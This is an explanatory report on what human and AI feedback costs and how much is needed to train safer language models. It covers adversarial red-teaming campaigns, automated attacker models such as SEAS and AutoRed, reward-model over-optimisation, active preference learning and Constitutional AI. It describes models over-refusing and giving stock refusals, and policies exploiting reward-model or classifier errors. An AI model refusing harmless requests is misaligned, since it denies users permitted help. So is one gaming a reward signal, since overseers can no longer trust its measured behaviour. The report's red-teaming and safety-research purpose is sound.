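|---|---|---|
| Working by hand | 20 minutes per success | 44 minutes per success |
| Using the tool | 13 minutes per success | 26 minutes per success |

At $20 an hour, adversarial training would raise the cost of a successful attack from $6.70 to $14.70 when written by hand, and from $4.30 to $8.70 when written with the tool. After training, the tool saved about 40 per cent of the time, but attacks written with it took longer than hand-written attacks had before training. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so every version of the filter trained on 166,210 examples. The improvement therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount.

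The successful attacks also became milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful examples against each filter, without knowing which filter each had gotten past. The worst of the ten against the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand. The worst against the final filter only implied that a character's father had died earlier. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the better filters. Members of the research team found more serious failures with the same tool because they had different ideas about where to look. The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to find a failure of any severity that met the rules, and a serious one might take a contractor much longer.

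Borderline cases also cost more to check. Two labellers disagreed on 10.2 per cent of the adversarial examples in the test data, compared with 0.39 per cent of the randomly drawn ones, and a more trusted person had to settle each disagreement.

The experiment may understate the difficulty for chatbots. People without special training could apply the rule about injuries, and the filter could be very cautious. It blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations with little effect on the quality of the stories, because the story-writing model could generate another. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would frustrate its users, so its developer has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely, which leaves more room for attacks.

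Ziegler and colleagues ran only three rounds of attacks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), on a task unrelated to safety. Crowdworkers read a paragraph and wrote statements that either followed from it or did not, and a model guessed which. Workers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model, if other workers agreed on the right answer. Workers who faced the same model throughout fooled it about as often at the end as at the beginning, but when the researchers retrained the model after every round, workers fooled it less and less often.

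The adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because they took longer to write and check. After 20 rounds, a model trained on statements written against the improving model made 26 per cent fewer errors on an expert-written test than one trained on ordinary statements. Ordinary statements gave better results for the first four rounds, however, so a developer who can afford only a small collection may be better off without adversarial data. All the statements concerned the same ten paragraphs, and the advantage of adversarial data disappeared on tests built from other texts.

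### The imbalance in Anthropic's training data

Anthropic's early RLHF dataset began with almost equal numbers of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but nearly all the later ones were about helpfulness.

| Model that workers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Harmlessness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 49% |
| Model choosing from several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% |
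| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 27% |

Bai and colleagues link the decline to their models having already learned to score very well on harmlessness by refusing. More comparisons of the same kind would have done little to change that. The decline also fits the idea that attacks become more expensive as models improve, but they do not give cost as the reason.

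The harmlessness reward model learned about harm almost entirely from an early model's replies to attacks. In the campaign that Ganguli and colleagues describe, workers also attacked RLHF models 7,871 times, but the researchers used those conversations to measure the models, not to train the reward model. The reward model's data on harm was therefore going out of date as the models improved.

### The side effect of rewarding harm

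Because red-teamers picked the more harmful reply each time, most comparisons after the first turn paired a bad reply with a slightly worse one. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few good answers to harmful requests.

The effect showed up in early versions of the trained models, which gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message. For example, they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. A flat refusal was easy to learn and already earned close to the highest possible score. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it, but their data contained almost no examples of this.

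They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They later recommended having workers choose the better reply, but that is not simple either. In an early trial, workers found it confusing to provoke bad behaviour while choosing the least harmful answer, and often made mistakes. Clearer instructions might help. A developer could also have one person write the attack and another judge the replies, but would then have to pay both.

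A safety team that buys attacks to produce harmlessness data also needs helpfulness data to balance it. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, usually preferring the reply that raters had rejected. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially in larger models.

### Automated attackers

A language model can write prompts far faster than a person. Bai and colleagues gave a large model about ten good human-written queries and had it produce more in the same style. They used 369,000 of these prompts for reinforcement learning, along with 137,000 from their crowdworker data, and found that the policy learned about equally well from both kinds.

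Writing prompts that make a model fail is harder to automate. By 2022, researchers had used an earlier collection of about 5,000 human conversations to build an automated attacker that drew out offensive remarks and private training data. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood had less success when they tried to train a language model to write stories that would fool their filter. They had no automatic way to tell whether a story really contained an injury. The model often wrote harmless stories that a filter wrongly blocked, and its stories were too similar to one another.

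Later projects used a safety classifier, an AI model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, to decide whether an attack had worked. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained an attacker model and a target model against each other. In each round, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts and the target answered each one five times, giving 125,000 replies for the classifier to label. The researchers then built comparisons in which safe replies were preferred to unsafe replies to the same prompt, for training the target, and prompts that worked were preferred to those that failed, for training the attacker. Both models learned from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, and no person had to judge the replies.

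| | Target before training | Target after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 55% of attacks succeed | 3% succeed |
| Attacker after three rounds | 95% succeed | 74% succeed |

The updated attacker still succeeded against the final target about three times in four, while the original attacker needed about 32 attempts per success, up from 2 at the start. A human red team would likewise find that its old ideas worked less often. A developer who tested the final target only with the original attacker would have thought it nearly safe. Some of the updated attacker's successes may reflect the classifier's mistakes, since the attacker could earn rewards by exploiting them. Even so, a low success rate for old prompts is weak evidence that a model can resist new ones.

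The system also depended on human work. The attacker learned from 16,000 prompts, part of a collection the researchers had built from crowdsourced material, manual rewriting and public datasets. Human experts wrote another 300 prompts that sounded aggressive but were harmless, to test whether a model was reacting to tone instead of meaning. After all three rounds, the target was still slightly less safe than some commercial models that people had extensively red-teamed by hand.

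Attacks that start from human prompts tend to stay close to them. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a model write attacks from scratch and then improve the weak ones. To save computing, they trained a second model to predict whether a prompt would work instead of trying every prompt on every target. The finished collection has 820 hard prompts and 6,342 medium ones. On a measure of how much the prompts differ in meaning, the hard set scored 0.83, compared with 0.29 to 0.67 for five other automated methods. The researchers did not report this score for human-written prompts, so the results do not show whether the model's prompts were more varied than people's.

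The hard prompts produced harmful replies from eight large models 44 to 84 per cent of the time, while four sets of human-written prompts did so at most 8 per cent of the time. The comparison is uneven because the researchers kept only hard prompts that were likely to succeed against six smaller models, and nobody had filtered the human-written sets in the same way. The human-written prompts had also been public for some time, so developers may have trained their models on them. The eight models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

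Automated attacks can compete with human attacks on price even when nearly every attempt fails. In one test, the attacker rewrote 50,000 prompts with the lowest predicted success. The first round produced 135 hard prompts, or one for every 370 attempts. At the human rate of $1.50 per attempt, each hard prompt would have cost $555. At the price that Banerjee and colleagues paid for conversations from a small model, 370 attempts would cost about 6 cents. The attacker here was a larger model, but even if it cost a hundred times as much to run, each hard prompt would cost about $6, close to what Anthropic's crowdworkers earned per success in 2022.

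The researchers also paired 2,000 of the medium prompts with refusals written by another model, mixed in 7,000 ordinary examples and trained a small model to imitate them. The attack success rate fell from 70 to 0.4 per cent on the hard set, which resembled the training prompts. It fell from 45 to 19 per cent on prompts from a different automated method, but rose from 2.6 to 3.7 per cent on prompts from another. A developer who relies on one automated attacker may therefore end up with a model that is safe mainly against that attacker.

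Developers now use automated attackers to train leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Automation removes much of the cost of writing prompts, but someone still has to decide which harms to look for and check whether the classifier detects them. Suitable attackers may also become harder to find, because the 2025 project needed a capable model with safety training weak enough that it would write attacks.

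### How researchers build attack datasets

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people in eight countries who build or use red-teaming datasets. Ten reused existing datasets, some because they had few others to choose from when they started, and some because they wanted results they could compare with earlier papers. Reusing a dataset saves money, but it carries over its creators' ideas about what counts as harm. One interviewee said that a popular dataset listed more than 100 harmful actions, but most were the same few reworded. Another found that many prompts in a second popular dataset differed only superficially.

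Nineteen of the 22 studied single messages instead of conversations. A model may refuse a request made outright but comply when someone works up to it gradually, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which some models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns. Longer conversations cost more to write and judge, which is probably why researchers tend to test single messages.

None of the 22 interviewees had red-teamed with experts from outside computing, although one said only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Several were unsure how to count a reply that engaged with a dangerous request but gave useless or fictional instructions. Anthropic's researchers had raised the same problem four years earlier. One interviewee's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models when its safety tests broke the company's terms of use, an obstacle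 OpenAI's own staff would not face.

Fifteen of the interviewees were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study reflects academic practice more than the work of large laboratories. Those laboratories can pay for specialists and test unreleased models. But outsiders rely on academic datasets to check companies' claims, and gaps in the datasets weaken those checks.

### Competitions and payment by result

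A developer can offer a prize or bounty for attacks that work instead of paying for every attempt. The bonus that Wallace and colleagues paid for fooling their model was a small version of this. Under a bounty, attackers aren't paid for failed attempts, but they may also take part for fun, practice or reputation. If they take part only for the money, the expected prize has to cover their time. For an attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, at Anthropic's 2022 rates, the prize would have to be at least $1,500 to $1,900, and higher if several people competed for it.

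Competitions can attract far more people than a developer could hire. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed the organiser of a contest that drew more than 2 million interactions. The contest set specific scenarios and constraints. The organiser valued the variety of people and ideas it brought in, but could not hire enough people to read the results. At one minute each, reading 2 million interactions would take about 33,000 hours and cost around $670,000 at $20 an hour. Software can do most of the sorting, though it may discard attacks it fails to recognise.

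A contest also needs a precise rule for winning. People agreed only moderately on whether Anthropic's red-teamers had succeeded, and such disagreements become more serious when a large prize depends on the answer. Organisers can avoid many disputes by setting a goal that is easy to check, such as making the model reveal a secret word. However, contestants will then look for the quickest way to meet that goal, and it is difficult to write a precise rule for subtler failures, such as bad advice that sounds sensible.

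## Theory and simulation of how many comparisons are needed

Researchers could measure directly how many comparisons RLHF needs by training the same model many times on different amounts of human data, but the labels would cost too much. They rely mostly on mathematics and simulated raters instead. These methods help explain what the number of comparisons depends on, though they don't give one number that fits every model.

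### Information in a single label

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less if the rater can be wrong. Suppose either output is equally likely to be better, and the rater picks the better one with probability p. The label then carries

1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This comes to one bit for a perfect rater and zero for a rater who guesses.

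Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63 per cent of comparisons. Suppose each is right with probability p and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63. Each is then right about 75 per cent of the time, and a label carries about 0.2 bits. The 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 collection would therefore hold about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, roughly a page or two of plain text. So little information can still change a model's behaviour, probably because pretraining has already taught the model to write both good and bad answers.

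If three such raters judge the same pair, their majority vote is right about 85 per cent of the time. But the second and third votes partly repeat the information in the first, so three labels provide more information when each is for a different pair.

| Labels | Total information |
|---|---|
| One label on one pair | 0.20 bits |
| Three labels on one pair | 0.46 bits |
| One label on each of three pairs | 0.59 bits |

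These figures assume that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, that the three pairs are unrelated and that raters do not share mistakes. The most important assumption is that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers err equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right only 63 per cent of the time, and each label carried about 0.05 bits of information, a quarter of the estimate above.

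The table also leaves out the cost of new pairs, which is reasonable for ordinary prompts but not for adversarial ones. If a successful attack costs $5 and a label costs 67 cents, labelling three attacks once each costs $17 for 0.59 bits, while labelling one attack three times costs $7 for 0.46 bits. Repeated labels then give nearly twice as much information per dollar, though they give no information about other kinds of attack.

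### Sample size under the Bradley-Terry model

Counting bits does not show how well a reward model will predict new choices. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed this for a simplified reward model. It describes each prompt and output by a list of d numbers, called features, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features would be the values in its last layer before the final output. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ*, and training finds the weights θ̂ that best fit n comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ

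‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

The left side is the typical error in the predicted score gap, averaged over the pairs that raters judged. Σ is the matrix that does this averaging, built from the differences in features within each pair. C is a fixed constant, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. γ equals 1/(2 + exp(LB) + exp(−LB)), where L is the greatest length of any feature list and B is the greatest length of the weights, so no score can exceed LB. The full result has another term for data that leave some weights undetermined.

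Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number also grows in proportion to d, which Liu and colleagues put at 4,096 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8,192 for one with 70 billion. Greater certainty requires very few extra comparisons, because cutting δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises log(1/δ) only from 3 to 7.

Large score differences can require many more comparisons. Raising the limit LB from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of comparisons in the bound by nearly 900. The bound covers the worst case, in which most pairs are so lopsided that their labels provide little information.

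Because the value of C is left open, a developer can use the bound to work out how the number of comparisons needed grows, but not how many to order. The bound also assumes that the features stay fixed, whereas developers usually retrain the whole reward model. A similar bound holds for InstructGPT's method of splitting each ranking into pairs, but Zhu and colleagues show that, with plenty of data, fitting the whole ranking at once makes better use of the same labels.

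### Coverage

The bound limits errors only on pairs like those in the data. A reward model can predict raters' choices well on average and still overrate an output that they almost never saw, which the policy then learns to produce.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with only four possible outputs in which choosing the output with the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. This can happen when a poor output appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck, because thousands of further comparisons among the other outputs will not correct its score.

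A "pessimistic" method solves that problem by lowering each output's score according to how uncertain that score is. Its loss is proportional to 1/√n times a term that measures how well the data cover the best policy's outputs. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They see the penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover.

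The total number of comparisons is a poor guide to safety. If one comparison in 5,000 includes a dangerous reply, a dataset of 250,000 contains about 50 of them. That may be too few for the reward model to detect unfamiliar kinds of dangerous reply, even if it is very accurate on the other comparisons.

Fresh comparisons can improve coverage as training proceeds. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared DPO on a fixed dataset with a version that collects new pairs from the latest policy after each update. Let C now measure how poorly the starting model covers the target policy, and let ε be the error allowed in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting model needs a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε². The version with fresh pairs needs a number proportional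 to C × ln(1/ε). When ε is 0.1, these expressions equal 100C and about 2.3C.

The gain arises because each batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the policy produces more of the outputs that matter and the next batch is more informative. Each batch must be large enough for the update to go in the right direction, and the required size depends on C. The logarithmic formula cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because noisy labels carry limited information, so it mainly describes how quickly a learner escapes poor coverage. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry choices and a simplified policy. Still, the result gives a theoretical reason for replacing the model regularly during collection, as Anthropic did in 2022.

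### Over-optimisation

Too few comparisons leave errors in the reward model, and optimising a policy hard enough against that model will exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect without paying human raters. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against them, and checked the results with the original "gold" model.

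As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. In one set of experiments, the policy wrote n outputs and the smaller model picked its favourite. If D is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

gold score = D (α − βD)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of over-optimisation. The score peaks at D = α/(2β), and beyond that point further optimisation does harm. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, log D replaced D inside the brackets.

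More data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while four times as many new comparisons gave a much better score. The 2,000 figure is specific to this experiment, which used labels without random errors. Gao and colleagues also warned that some of OpenAI's other results contradicted their finding that larger reward models need about as much data as smaller ones to do noticeably better than chance.

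DPO can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

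None of this told developers how far a policy can safely drift for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit:

average gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats training as a search for the best of many random draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of m draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m), which gives the limit.

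Suppose 1 per cent of outputs are relevant to each prompt. The table shows the drift beyond which a larger K no longer raises the limit.

| Comparisons | Limit on average gain | Useful drift (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 |

Each tenfold increase in data raises the limit by less than the one before. A developer may gain nothing from buying more comparisons unless they also loosen the drift limit, but loosening it without buying more comparisons risks over-optimisation.

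Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm rule with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, up to 300,000 comparisons, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. This close fit is better evidence for the rule than the proof is, because the proof assumes that judging one output reveals nothing about the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise. The rule predicts only average quality, so a policy could achieve the predicted gain and still fail badly on rare prompts.

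### Representing many people

All these results assume that there is one set of preferences to learn. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, argues that a diverse population makes the problem far harder. It describes a "trilemma": no RLHF system can closely represent diverse values, withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions, and keep its data and computation manageable all at once. It says that current systems use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, while representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million.

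The first of these figures is too low, since even OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project used far more.

The second figure does not follow from the paper's definition of representation, which requires the estimated value of a policy to be within ε of its average value across the population. Suppose each person rates one policy between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. Under a standard sampling bound, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough for 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is one million or eight billion. With 10 million to 100 million ratings, a developer could repeat this for roughly 540 to 5,400 separate groups. Figures that large therefore make more sense if the aim is to represent each group, which the definition does not require.

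Sahoo and colleagues also give a minimum amount of computation, proportional to 2^d/(ε²nδ), where d is the number of features that describe a context and δ is the permitted chance of performing unacceptably under attack or changed conditions. With 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ possible contexts, so the computation would be enormous if each needed its own answer. But people's preferences in different contexts are usually related. Someone who dislikes rudeness in one setting will probably dislike it in many others. If the effects of the features add up, Zhu and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to d instead of doubling with each new feature. Sahoo and colleagues' formula also divides by n, which they use elsewhere for the size of the population. If n has the same meaning here, representing a larger population takes less computation, which is the opposite of what they argue.

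The paper acknowledges that its "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning and may overstate how many comparisons are needed in particular settings. It does not test how close real systems come to the worst case, so it is weak evidence for any specific number.

The paper's narrower claim, taken from earlier work, is more convincing. It says that one score cannot represent people who want different things. If 70 per cent of people prefer output A and 30 per cent prefer B, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will score A 0.85 higher than B. A policy that initially gave each output half the time would, after training with the penalty weight τ at 0.25, give A to 97 per cent of users. More comparisons only make the estimate of the gap more precise. To serve the minority, a developer has to change the method, for example by training different reward models for different groups.

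### Choosing what to ask, and whom

Active selection favours the comparisons likely to give the reward model the most information, though it had mixed results in the 2017 experiment. In the Bradley-Terry model, a label's Fisher information, which measures how precisely it pins down the scores, is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the rater picks output A. An even match gives about 25 times as much information as one in which P is 0.99, if the outputs differ equally in their features. The rater's choice in an even match is hard to predict, but a small change in the score gap changes P most when the match is even. Pairs are also more informative when they differ in ways that the earlier data did not cover.

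The choice of rater can also matter. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score gap by a reliability number for each rater. On a close pair, doubling this number quadruples the information in a label. A specialist who is twice as reliable in this sense could replace up to four ordinary raters, but would cost 4.5 times as much as one of them if the wages were $90 and $20 an hour. The calculation changes with the subject, because someone who judges medical answers well may be no better than average on computer code.

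Many selection methods choose the pairs with the most uncertain score gaps. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels. Suppose the reward model puts one gap between 1 and 5 and another between −0.3 and 0.4. The first gap is more uncertain, but its sign is already known. Another label on the second pair could settle which output is better.

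Zhao and Jun's method distributes labels to make the highest ratio of uncertainty to score gap among the pairs as small as possible. The number of labels needed to get every pair right grows roughly with the square of this ratio, so halving the smallest gap can quadruple the number of labels. Zhao and Jun describe their guarantee as the first for this problem to depend on how hard the particular pairs are instead of on the worst case. They also prove a lower limit that matches the guarantee's main term up to a factor set by the largest score gap.

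The guarantee counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally serious. Zhao and Jun defend this by arguing that a reward model should rank all the answers, not just find the best one. But preferring working bomb instructions to a refusal could do far more harm than confusing two almost identical refusals. People are also least likely to have a settled preference on close pairs. A safety team would probably want to weight each pair by the harm a mistake could cause, which this method does not do.

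Small experiments have found modest gains from active selection. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used an existing reward model as the rater and trained a language model with 70 million parameters. With 1,400 comparisons, the trained model predicted 59.7 per cent of new choices correctly under the best selection method, against 56.1 per cent under random selection. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 per cent, but these came from a single run. Random selection apparently did worse with more data, so chance may account for part of the larger gain.

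### "Efficient Exploration at Scale"

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind found a tenfold saving. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma model, using 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science.

For each prompt, the model wrote 16 replies, which can form 120 pairs. The reward model had an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to it, each with different random starting weights. Each network estimated the probability that one reply would beat another. The researchers calculated how much the 100 estimates varied for each pair and sent the rater the pair with the most variation. After every 64 choices, they updated the reward model, the ensemble and the policy, and moved on to new prompts.

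In one example, the task was to classify a comment about the water in vegetables as positive or negative. The ensemble's predictions differed least for the replies "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They differed most for "positive" and "Neutral.", where a rater's choice would give the reward model information about which answer the rater considered correct.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model. At 67 cents each, the labels would cost less than $13,400 instead of $134,000. If each label took an expert half an hour at $90 an hour, they would cost less than $900,000 instead of $9 million. These figures exclude the extra computing needed to generate 16 replies instead of 2.

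Choosing which pairs to compare accounts for only part of the saving. Two simpler methods that picked pairs at random also did much better than ordinary RLHF. One retrained the models after every 25,600 choices, and the other updated them after every 64. Frequent updates had previously made performance collapse partway through training, which the researchers prevented by adding a small positive number to each reward signal. They also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but could not get competitive results.

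The paper's much larger figure, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate against the starting model:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are fitted to the results. Extending the curves suggests that one million choices with the new method would match one billion with ordinary RLHF. One billion is 5,000 times the number of choices used for ordinary RLHF in the experiment, and small errors in the curve matter a great deal when it is extended that far. If b were 0.09 instead of 0.10, with a unchanged, reaching an 80 per cent win rate would take nearly three times as many choices.

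The rater was also simulated. It was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, and trained on real human choices. It scored both replies, converted the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and picked one at random according to that probability. Its choices therefore included random errors, but not the effects of fatigue or changing standards. The same simulator then judged the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. A policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have scored well, and a method that learns faster may also find those mistakes faster. All the methods faced the same judge, so the tenfold result is good evidence that selection and frequent updates reduce the number of labels needed with a consistent rater, though the size of the reduction with human raters is still unknown.

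Human raters would also slow the process. The 20,000 choices came in about 312 batches, each with replies from a newly updated model. If a vendor delivered one batch a week, the work would take six years. A developer could use larger batches, but updating the model helps less when it happens less often.

The main limitation for safety is that the prompts were general, not adversarial. Writing 16 replies to each prompt gives a rare failure more chances to appear. If one reply in 10,000 is dangerous, about 32 of 20,000 prompts would produce at least one dangerous reply, compared with 4 with only two replies each. The rater would see that reply only if the ensemble disagreed about it. If all 100 networks wrongly agreed that it was good, the method would miss it. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending the method to select prompts as well as replies, which could help more with rare failures.

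### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Money spent on demonstrations, the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, cannot be spent on comparisons. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested how much this split matters. They trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following, summarisation and helpfulness, spending 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the budget on demonstrations and the rest mostly on comparisons for DPO.

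The exact split between demonstrations and comparisons mattered little. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a range covering 55 to 75 per cent of possible splits came within 10 per cent of the best result on most tasks. This range generally widened with model size and when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. Extreme splits were riskier. In the tests with unequal costs, the researchers left out the option of buying no demonstrations because it consistently did worse than the others.

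Wang and colleagues recommend trying the five splits on a small model, finding the range that works well and using its midpoint for the large one. On models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this gave a result within 5 per cent of the best in 94 per cent of cases. The developer then doesn't have to repeat the whole search on an expensive model. However, they have not tested the method at the scale of leading models, and most of their budgets stopped at 15,000 examples.

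None of the four tasks measured safety, where a 10 per cent tolerance could be far too wide. If the best split made a model respond safely to 99 per cent of dangerous requests, a split within 10 per cent of that result could score as low as 89 per cent, with eleven times as many unsafe replies. A safety team could use the same procedure, but it would need a much narrower tolerance and enough dangerous prompts in the test to measure such small differences.

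## Experiments that replace human judgements with AI judgements

In AI feedback, a language model called the judge makes the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. The developer writes principles for judging replies, such as preferring the less harmful one. The judge reads a prompt and two replies, then picks the reply that better fits the principles. A reward model then learns from these choices, as in RLHF.

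Liu and colleagues describe this as replacing the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B with the probability that a model does. The outcome depends on how closely the two probabilities match, and buying more AI labels does not bring them closer. Suppose 40 per cent of people prefer A but the AI judge picks A 55 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on a million of the judge's choices will reliably score A above B, even though most people prefer B.

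### Constitutional AI

The method began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a helpful assistant harmless without paying anyone to label harmful replies. They kept human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness people supplied only a list of 16 principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

In the first of two training stages, the researchers gave red-team prompts to a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied. They then asked the model to criticise its own reply according to a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite it. In one example, the model first recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then wrote in its revised reply that this was an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers collected four rewrites per prompt and trained a new model to imitate them. The criticisms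 were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewrites were still generally less harmful than the original replies.

The second stage used AI comparisons. The new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a judge answered a multiple-choice question about which was better under one of the principles. The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two options to compute a graded label. If it gave option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.2, the label for A was 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than rounding to 1 or 0. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited those labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. This helped keep the policy from learning extreme replies, because a label of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of only 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula.

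The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Human labels for the harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $122,000 at 67 cents each.

Crowdworkers then made 8,135 comparisons of the finished models for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. They judged the models trained on AI labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and not much less helpful. The new models were also less evasive, almost always explaining their objections to sensitive questions, where Anthropic's earlier models had often given a stock refusal.

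The instructions changed along with the source of the labels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI labels. The human harmlessness labels were collected when workers tended to reward evasive replies. For the new tests, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. A model trained on the older labels therefore learned a behaviour that the tests penalised. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, but the team would have had to pay for them, whereas it could update the AI labels by rewriting a principle and running the judge again.

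AI labels did not prevent over-optimisation. Models trained for too long became harsh towards users or added the same reassurance to most replies, telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction reduced the problem.

### Human and AI labels on the same replies

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had a large PaLM 2 model label pairs of replies that people had already labelled. They then trained one small policy on each set of labels and asked people to judge the results.

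| Human verdict on the trained policy | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two policies directly. AI labels did better on harmlessness, but this may be because the human labels were weak. They came from Anthropic's 2022 collection, in which workers and researchers often disagreed and many comparisons were between a bad reply and a slightly worse one. Evaluators also marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a refusal would have counted as harmless.

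With the best instructions for each task, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78 per cent of summaries, 69 per cent of helpful replies and 72 per cent of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compare the figure for summaries with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement among OpenAI's own raters and researchers. The comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been very confident. Smaller judges did worse, and the smallest agreed with the human labels on 63 per cent of summaries. Asking the large judge to reason through each pair 16 times and averaging the answers also lowered agreement, to between 73 and 76 per cent. Repeated votes from one model may therefore add little, because they share the same errors.

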